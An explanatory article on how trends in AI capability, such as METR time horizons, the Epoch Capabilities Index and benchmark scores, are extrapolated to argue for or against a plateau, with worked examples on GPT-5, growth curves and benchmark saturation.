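# How trends in AI capability are extrapolated to argue for or against a plateau

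## What does it mean to say that AI progress has reached a plateau?

An AI plateau is a lasting end, or near end, to gains in the capability of AI models. These are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers release new models every few months, and people judge whether progress has stalled by comparing the newest frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) with earlier ones, usually by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. They then extrapolate, extending the trend to dates for which there are no data. Both people who expect AI to overtake human experts within a few years and people who think the technology is close to its limits argue this way.

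### Four claims under one word

In ordinary use "plateau" covers four different claims:

- Capability has stopped rising.
- Capability still rises, but more slowly than before.
- Each further gain costs more than the last, in money, computing power or data.
- Users no longer notice the gains.

Strictly, only a stop is a plateau. A lower rate of gain is a slowdown.

In 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had warned of a "wall" since 2022, claimed that AI progress had stopped. After reports that larger models were bringing diminishing returns, Marcus told Time, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a weaker claim to reporters at a product launch in April 2026. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Pachocki described recent progress that way but also predicted "extremely significant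 improvements in the medium term". Pachocki was complaining about the pace of progress and does not believe in a plateau. The remark may not even mean that progress had slowed, since progress can be as fast as it was the year before and still disappoint an optimist.

A new report from AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of the field, raised the complaint about cost again in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises it as saying that scaling (improving models by using more computing power and data) is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published a study of progress inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with no strong diminishing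 returns in sight that would prevent a further speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The two documents point to different conclusions about returns, and outsiders will struggle to tell which is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even if each gain costs more than it used to, a company that triples its spending can still make gains faster than before.

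Whether users notice that AI has improved depends on what they use it for. Someone who has a chatbot tidy up emails got good results years ago, and can't tell from that task whether models have improved at research mathematics. Users may also feel that a faster version of the same model is progress, even though it can't do anything new.

A complete stop in AI progress would also meet most of the other definitions of a plateau. If capability stopped rising, its rate of gain would be zero, no amount of money would buy further improvement, and users would eventually stop noticing anything new. But slower gains, diminishing returns on spending, or a lack of noticeable improvement do not imply that capability has stopped rising. Marcus makes this invalid inference when he goes from "diminishing returns" to "stuck."

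### Where the gains come from

Another mistake is to treat a plateau in one ingredient of AI progress as a plateau in overall progress. Avoiding this requires defining a few terms.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Developers track it by the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen. In the later stage of reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

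Reinforcement learning made reasoning models possible. These models, such as OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, write out long intermediate working before they answer. This takes inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A developer can therefore get a better answer from an existing model by using more inference compute.

Claims in 2024 that AI had hit a wall were largely about pre-training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that the returns from scaling it up had plateaued. The think tank CFG replied that it would be a mistake to read this as a hard ceiling on AI progress, and later figures support that reply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Their pre-training losses were roughly the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, and much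 of the gain came from RL. OpenAI wrote when it released o3 that more computation improved performance in RL just as it had in pre-training. The comparison shows that capability can rise sharply while pre-training loss stays flat, but one pair of models cannot show how long developers can keep switching from one source of improvement to another.

### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about a plateau are about the shape of a curve, and nearly all of them use one or more of three shapes. In the formulas below, $y$ is the quantity on the chart, $t$ is time and $a$ is the starting value.

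Linear growth adds the same amount $b$ in every period:

$$y = a + bt$$

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. The doubling time $d$ is the time the quantity takes to double:

$$y = a \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

An S-curve, also called logistic or sigmoid, starts almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling $K$. The constant $c$ equals $K/a - 1$, which makes the curve start at $a$:

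$$y = \frac{K}{1 + c \cdot 2^{-t/d}}$$

In the table, each of them starts at 1. The linear quantity gains 5 per period, the exponential one doubles every period, and the S-curve grows at nearly the same rate as the exponential at first but has a ceiling of 64. The log columns give the base-2 logarithm, which is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the value.

| Period | Linear | log | Exponential | log | S-curve | log |
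|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 21 | 4.4 | 16 | 4 | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 31 | 5.0 | 64 | 6 | 32.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 41 | 5.4 | 256 | 8 | 51.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 51 | 5.7 | 1,024 | 10 | 60.3 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 61 | 5.9 | 4,096 | 12 | 63.0 | 6.0 |

On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. Linear growth is a straight line, exponential growth stays almost flat for a while and then shoots up, and the S-curve is shaped like an S. The S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling and comes just before period 6 in the table. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis, while the S-curve climbs almost straight at first and then flattens.

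Linear growth also flattens on a logarithmic axis. By period 12, the linear quantity and the S-curve have nearly the same log values, and both lines appear to be leveling off. Only the S-curve actually is, because the linear quantity will keep growing by 5 every period.

Charts of AI progress use both kinds of axis and plot different quantities. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model capability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

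Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, when its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model 15 points ahead of another has a time horizon about eight times as long, so the same series of models can show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, so that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

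The logarithm also clears up the claim that each gain costs more. Suppose that capability $C$ grows with the logarithm of the resources $R$ that go into a model:

$$C = k \log_2 R$$

Every doubling of resources then adds the same amount $k$. The first doubling, from 1 unit to 2, takes one extra unit, while the tenth, from 512 to 1,024, takes 512 extra units for the same gain. Returns diminish severely, but the formula has no ceiling. If resources double every year, capability rises by $k$ every year. If they later double only every three years, capability growth slows to a third of that pace, but capability levels off only if resources do.

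### From a chart to a forecast

The usual argument from a trend has five steps. All five appear in the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

1. Choose a measure. The paper uses the 50% time horizon on 170 software and research tasks, most of which the researchers had skilled people complete against the clock.
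2. Plot the models by release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. For o3 it was 110 minutes.
3. Fit a curve. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.
4. Assume that whatever produced the curve will persist.
5. Read off a future value. The researchers asked when the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours.

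A simple calculation puts a one-month time horizon at the end of 2028. A working month is about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings, which take 3.7 years at 207 days each. The paper's central estimate is somewhat later, mid-2029, because o3 lies above the fitted line and the researchers read the date off the line. Their range is mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction, but mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the closing summary.

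The whole forecast depends on the assumption that the trend will continue, but the chart doesn't show this. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their error analysis covers matters such as the limited number of tasks and models, but not future changes in the trend or doubt about whether the test tasks resemble real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omitted sources. The true range is therefore wider than the printed one, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the data.

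The assumption can also fail because progress is faster than the trend. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made the same calculation from a later starting point. The best measured horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra took it as a sign that the forecast had been much too conservative.

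People who doubt such forecasts mostly criticize the choice of measure or the assumption that the trend will continue. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure and notes how often people post METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google find in their own work. Those who doubt that the trend will continue argue that budgets, data or computing power cannot keep growing as they have, and that the exponential will turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

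People who expect the gains to continue dispute the same two steps in the argument from a flattening chart to a plateau. The first is the step from the chart to AI capability. If the chart shows benchmark scores flattening near 100%, they reply that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The second is the assumption that the slowdown will persist. They reply that a new training method, or AI's own help with AI research, can restart a slowing trend. Both camps argue less about how the curve is fitted. The one large exception is the dispute over whether anyone can tell an exponential from an S-curve before it bends.

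In December 2026, the best models score at or near the top of tests that were hard for their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind, however. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

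## Why can the same new model look like a stall and a leap?

Any claim about the pace of AI starts by comparing a new model with an older one, and the choice of older model can determine whether the new one looks like a stall or a leap before anyone fits a curve. The best-documented case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Within weeks, the New Yorker, New Scientist and the Financial Times had each presented it as a sign that progress was slowing or might be ending. Other writers saw the same model as a massive improvement.

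### The reports of a stall

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote the New Yorker article and summarised it in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). He judges GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, in contrast to the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. Newport attributes those leaps to pre-training. He says that at some point after GPT-4, companies found that bigger pre-training runs brought diminishing returns, so from autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for specific types of task. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Newport argues that post-training can bring better products, but no more large leaps.

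New Scientist made the weaker claim that progress was slowing. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked which benchmarks showed this and reported the answer in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But GPT-4 had scored too high on both tests for another gain as large, since even a perfect model could have added only 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

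The Financial Times asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" Mowshowitz reviews the newspaper's reasons for asking in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025). Users wanted the older GPT-4o back, GPT-5 did nothing totally new, and Gary Marcus called it a "central icon" of what he considered a failed attempt to reach human-level AI by scaling. The newspaper also quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on the growing interest in applications of AI. It left out his next sentence, which described the technology as "still proceeding very rapidly", but added it after he complained.

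These are weak grounds. The petition for GPT-4o, which more than 4,000 people signed, is evidence of which chatbot people liked. On METR's current tasks, GPT-5 has a far longer time horizon, at 214 minutes against about 5 for GPT-4o. Marcus's point fails because OpenAI had not scaled up much, so a small gain from GPT-5 is weak evidence about scaling. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was not a major scale-up over GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. The forecaster Peter Wildeford adds, in *GPT-5* (2025), that the computing power for a model ten times the size of GPT-4.5 was not due until the end of the year.

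### Lovely's reply

Lovely objects that the critics judged the two models against different baselines. They compared GPT-5 with many rivals from the previous few months, but they remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on GPT-3.5, which refined a model nearly a year old, so when GPT-4 arrived a few months later, users got more than a year of progress at once. Competition then pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, so the same progress reached the public in smaller steps.

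How large an advance GPT-5 appears to be depends heavily on which of these baselines one uses. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* puts GPT-5 at 74.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, at 74.5%. Lovely instead compares GPT-5 with GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, which solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 65% for GPT-5 in a different run. On a composite of leading benchmarks, the original GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

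In METR's original figures, the time horizon grew about 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It doubled every 6.7 months during the first step and every 6.1 months during the second, so progress was slightly faster. Lovely concedes too much by calling the second step a relative slowdown, because that ignores how long each step took. Epoch AI compared the same steps using slightly different figures, 36-fold and 25-fold, and found both consistent with the longer trend.

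Lovely also worried about the effect on policy. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz shares the worry but doubts that the release led to the chip decision, since these officials had favoured chip sales for months before GPT-5 gave them a talking point.

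### One model, two baselines

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of its estimates on a larger set of tasks, allows a direct test of Lovely's argument. If a horizon grows from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in $\Delta t$ days, its doubling time is

$$d = \frac{\Delta t}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and the first GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The table compares each of them with GPT-5.

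| | o3 to GPT-5 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Days between releases | 113 | 877 |
| Horizon in minutes | 121 to 214 | 3.5 to 214 |
| Growth | 1.8-fold | 61-fold |
| Doubling time | 137 days | 148 days |
| 95% range of growth | 0.7 to 4.2-fold | 22 to 169-fold |
| 95% range of doubling time | 55 days to no growth | 119 to 196 days |

The modest step and the huge leap imply nearly the same rate of growth. A horizon that doubles every 148 days grows only 1.7-fold in 113 days, so someone who expected steady exponential growth should have expected GPT-5 to improve on o3 by about as much as it did. To repeat the 61-fold leap in that time, the horizon would have had to double every 19 days. METR's older tasks give longer doubling times for the step and the leap, 204 and 188 days, but these are also close to each other.

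The confidence intervals weaken this conclusion. METR's 95% intervals are 74 to 201 minutes for o3, 117 to 480 for GPT-5 and 1.6 to 6.9 for GPT-4. The ranges in the table come from a rough calculation that treats the errors in any two models' horizons as independent. On that assumption, the data don't rule out that GPT-5 was worse than o3. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much more reliable, because an error of a factor of two matters little when the estimated increase is a factor of 61.

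Treating the errors in the two estimates as independent overstates the uncertainty in their ratio, though, because all the models attempted the same tasks. If the set happens to contain many long tasks that suit AI, the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 both come out too high, and their ratio changes less. A METR researcher makes this point in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical essay from April 2026. The essay argues that METR's data show the trend over several years but are too noisy over shorter periods. The researcher replies that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the tasks, and that the differences between models are generally significant. Both can be right, because GPT-5 was probably better than o3, but these two estimates are too imprecise to show how fast progress was between them.

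The short comparison is also more sensitive to measurement error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and the older models' horizons stayed the same, the doubling time measured from GPT-4 would rise from 148 days to 156, while the doubling time measured from o3 would rise from 137 days to 226.

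The close match between 137 and 148 days is therefore partly luck. GPT-5's step from o3 fits the longer trend, so it was not evidence of a stall. But it would also have fitted a slowdown that began in April 2025, and distinguishing a continuing trend from a slowdown required results from later models.

People who followed the trend took GPT-5's release calmly. Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's first measurement was 2 hours 17 minutes, well within that range. He concluded that AI was advancing as fast as before, and that GPT-5 was evidence against an optimistic theory that more RL would bring extremely rapid gains during 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, revised a forecast at the time of the release, but wrote on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 was not the main reason.

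### Choices that tilt a comparison

As the o3 and GPT-4 figures suggest, a new model looks like a small advance when compared with a recent rival and an enormous one when compared with a distant ancestor. The best correction is to compare the strongest model available at one date with the strongest at another, whoever made them. This can be difficult because nobody may have run the older model on newer tests. Epoch AI could not get scores for the March 2023 GPT-4 on three benchmarks, so it used the June 2023 version for two of them and an April 2024 version for the third. Since the later versions were probably better, using them understates the gain.

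When releases are close together, progress looks slow if one looks only at the gain from each model to the next. Converting gains to rates corrects this, but over very short intervals it can make progress look too fast. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 27% longer than that of xAI's Grok 4, released 29 days earlier. At that rate, the horizon would double every 85 days, far faster than the trend, but each model's estimate lies well inside the other's confidence interval. A rate is reliable only when the interval is long enough for the gain to exceed the measurement error, which for METR's horizons means a year or more.

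Version names created much of the disappointment with GPT-5. After GPT-3 and GPT-4, a new whole number suggested another leap, and Cal Newport judged the model against that expectation when he complained on NPR that it was not the transformative technology "we had been promised" (Georgetown University, *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*). OpenAI had already released much of the progress since GPT-4 under other names. Wildeford thinks it should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, its first reasoning model, while Lovely suggests o3, announced in December 2024. If it had done either, the model released in August would have been a routine update. The name can also make GPT-5 look like a bigger leap than it was, because anyone who compares it with GPT-4 credits it with everything that o1 and o3 had already achieved. Names can even mislead people about a model's age, as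 when Calcalist called GPT-4o a "more than two-year-old model" when it was 15 months old, apparently confusing it with GPT-4. Checking release dates helps avoid these mistakes.

A new model can look like a leap partly because it gets more inference compute than the old one. Lovely's own example from mathematics compares GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning and scored 9.3%, with GPT-5 Pro, the expensive version that reasons longest and scored nearly 97%. The gain is real, but part of it comes from spending more on each answer. In Epoch AI's records, a single version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 66%, 77% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The records do not include the settings, but different amounts of reasoning are a likely cause. That 14-point spread is larger than the 3-point gain from o3 to GPT-5 on the same test. A new model can also look like a stall if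 people compare its fast mode with the old model's slow one, as many users did when ChatGPT started choosing the mode for them. A fair comparison fixes the cost or time per answer, or plots the scores at several levels of either.

Brundage used this to explain why people disagree so much about the pace of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, progress is steady at any given speed, cost and level of public access, but looks faster in reasoning models than in quick ones, and fastest in models that companies have not released.

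Comparisons of public models depend on how long companies hold models back. Public progress looks slower than progress inside the companies when that delay grows, and faster for a while when it shrinks, as it did after GPT-4. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so GPT-5 was not OpenAI's best model in every field. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable models. Dating models from when their developers finished training them would correct for the delay, but outsiders seldom know that date, so they usually compare public models only with each other.

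A new model often looks like a stall to the average user because older models already answered many everyday questions correctly. On those questions, a better model can only be faster or cheaper. Wildeford, who estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users do not pay for it, says that most people who vote on blind comparisons of chatbots can no longer tell a good model from a great one. Experts with hard problems are more likely to notice a gain, but they don't always find one. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, found GPT-5 no noticeable improvement for mathematical work. Progress is easiest to see when the old model sometimes failed a task, the new one does not always pass it, and the judge can recognise a good answer.

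Hand-picked examples can support either side. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, has long asked image generators for an "otter on a plane using wifi", and set out the results in *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* (2025). The pictures go from hopeless attempts in 2021 to convincing ones. Reusing one prompt holds the task constant, but this prompt covers only image generation, where AI improved greatly, and it can't measure further gains once the otter looks right. Mollick's comparison in November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, used two different tasks. It contrasted a machine's poem about otters with an agent "debating statistical methodology" less than 1,000 days later. Each task shows its own model at its best. A sceptic can instead pick a single silly mistake to show a new model at its worst. To correct for both kinds of selection, one can choose a varied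 set of prompts in advance, run each of them several times on both models, and have people judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

None of these corrections settles what counts as an equal amount of progress. Equal doubling times mean equal rates of progress only if every doubling of the time horizon counts as the same amount. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, so nobody can measure whether a model was a "big leap" or a "small increment".

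### Did the gains become narrower?

Newport's most interesting claim is that progress has narrowed to whatever post-training can target. The argument about baselines doesn't settle this, because GPT-5 could be far better than GPT-4 on METR's software tasks even if the claim is true. If it is true, scores outside mathematics and programming should have barely moved after developers turned to post-training. Epoch AI's records, which cover five quite different skills, offer a way to check. The table uses versions of GPT-4o from the second half of 2024 and gives the best score where Epoch AI lists several for one version.

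| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming | 23% | 80% | no score |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 49% | 82% | 85% |
| SimpleBench | Common-sense reasoning | 18% | 53% | 57% |
| VPCT | Physics of simple pictured scenes | 40% | 52% | 66% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with Newport's account. Post-training isn't known especially for improving common sense or image understanding, yet GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o at both. OpenAI also found large gains in reliability. *AISN 61 OpenAI Releases GPT-5* reports that in OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations about health, the rate of invented claims was 1.6% for GPT-5 and 12.9% for o3.

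A few weeks before the release, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Growth was uneven, however. Tesla's self-driving software was slow to improve, and its time horizon doubled only about once every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and many of its estimates extend beyond the lengths of the tasks in the benchmarks.

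None of this refutes one version of Newport's claim, because the questions in all five of Epoch AI's benchmarks have checkable answers, and RL works best on such questions. Wildeford argues that benchmarks as a whole overstate general improvement, since the easiest tasks to score are also the easiest to train on. In Wildeford's experience, GPT-5 wrote worse when it reasoned for longer, but nobody had good enough tests of writing or open-ended research to settle whether this was typical.

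Later releases refuted the suggestion that AI in August 2025 would not get much better for a while. In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The best score on that index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If progress had narrowed to far fewer kinds of task, a broad index should have risen more slowly.

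Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's corrected figures from March, more than three times GPT-5's 214 minutes. Without the tasks that METR has made public, on which the model did unusually well, the estimate was still 7 hours 11 minutes. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the reaction to METR's latest results as going from "feverish to panicked". But these results concern software, where Newport had granted that AI was useful, so they refute the forecast much more clearly than they refute the claim about narrowness.

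The near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 is a gain on tasks far from ordinary programming, but the benchmark's games still have a clear measure of success. The gap that Newport pointed to remains where success is harder to define, as in METR's trial in which models designed evaluations.

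## What do benchmark scores and capability scales measure?

A benchmark score is the percentage of a test's tasks that a model gets right. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, gains shrink as models approach that limit, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. This limited GPT-5's gains on MMLU and HumanEval. Researchers have therefore built scales with no maximum, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, but these rest on assumptions of their own.

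### Why scores flatten near 100%

The odds of success are the chance that a model succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. A model that scores 73% has odds of about 2.7 to 1. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because it has no upper or lower limit. The logistic function, written $\sigma$, turns log-odds $x$ back into a score $p$:

$$p = \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

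Suppose each new model adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Starting from 27%, the next scores are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 7, although every step is the same size in log-odds. Even the last step cuts the failure rate by more than half, from 12% to 5%.

The table compares this steady improvement with an accelerating one and a slowing one.

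| Model | Steady log-odds | Score | Accelerating log-odds | Score | Slowing log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 2nd | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3rd | 1 | 73.1% | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.8 | 69.0% |
| 4th | 2 | 88.1% | 2.6 | 93.1% | 1.4 | 80.2% |
| 5th | 3 | 95.3% | 4.2 | 98.5% | 1.8 | 85.8% |

All three sets of scores flatten. The accelerating models have the smallest final gain, 5.4 points, because they have few tasks left to get right. Near 0%, the opposite happens, and steady improvement looks like exponential growth. If the log-odds rise in equal steps from −4 to −1, the scores are 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%.

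The best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 14 months. In July 2025, the best score was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

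Going from 13% to 38%, a gain of 25 points, added 1.4 to the log-odds, while going from 83.0% to 97.6%, a gain of only 14.6 points, added 2.1. But the test is too small to measure such a high score precisely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revised tier of 41 unpublished problems, and 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of them. With one more failure, Astra's log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, and with a perfect score they would have been infinite. The original version had 48 unpublished problems, so scores from before and after the revision aren't strictly comparable.

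Researchers can make room for higher scores again by writing a harder test. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. The same model therefore scored 97.6% on one mathematics test and 3% on another. The harder test also misses some differences in ability, because some of the four models that scored zero on it have different scores on Tier 4.

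A score also depends on how the testers run the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark's games when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected. Faulty questions can also lower the highest achievable score. If 5% of the marking is wrong, even a flawless model will score only about 95%, and the leveling-off on the chart will look like a plateau in AI.

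### How common is saturation?

Benchmarks were already reaching saturation before the current generation of models. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 language and image processing benchmarks and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks in more detail. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models are merely indistinguishable, they call it stagnated, because better models may separate again later. Their index takes the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divides it by the random error one would expect in that gap, $SE$:

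$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 for which it was at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how the error is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it from the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, has 198 questions, and the five best scores in OpenAI's September comparison run from 93.7% to 96.0%. The study's formula gives it an index of 0.93, or very high. Using the full 198 instead of its square root would give 0.34, or moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category out of five, though the ranking barely changed. The "nearly half"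 figure is therefore uncertain, but comparisons of which benchmarks are more saturated are fairly reliable.

The index also can't distinguish a test that models have solved from one they almost entirely fail. The new Erdős benchmark, where one model scored 3% and four scored zero, gets 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can cluster at low scores, and they do not treat such clusters as solved tasks. Their data don't support claims that AI has mastered half of the tests in the study or has stopped improving on them.

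A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller error, which automatically lowers the index. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

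### The dispute over Mollick's charts

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick published four charts of benchmark scores with exponential curves drawn through them, as evidence that AI was improving exponentially. The charts covered GPQA Diamond; GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human professionals; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions; and Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles. An essay in reply, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, objected that an exponential curve rises without limit, while none of the four scores can exceed 100%.

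The curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and had reached 87% by early March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The critic points out that this is impossible, since AI can't beat human experts more than 100% of the time. The curve for GPQA had already hit the ceiling, where Mollick's chart turned it flat, and it lay above the real scores of the eight newest models. The samples were also small, with five models on the GDPval chart and seven on the puzzle chart. Mollick had conceded in a separate post on X that the improvement was "technically" logistic.

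The critic is right that the charts don't show exponential growth, but wrong to take them as evidence that improvement in AI is slowing. Steady improvement in log-odds produces an S-shaped series of scores, and so do the accelerating models in the table above.

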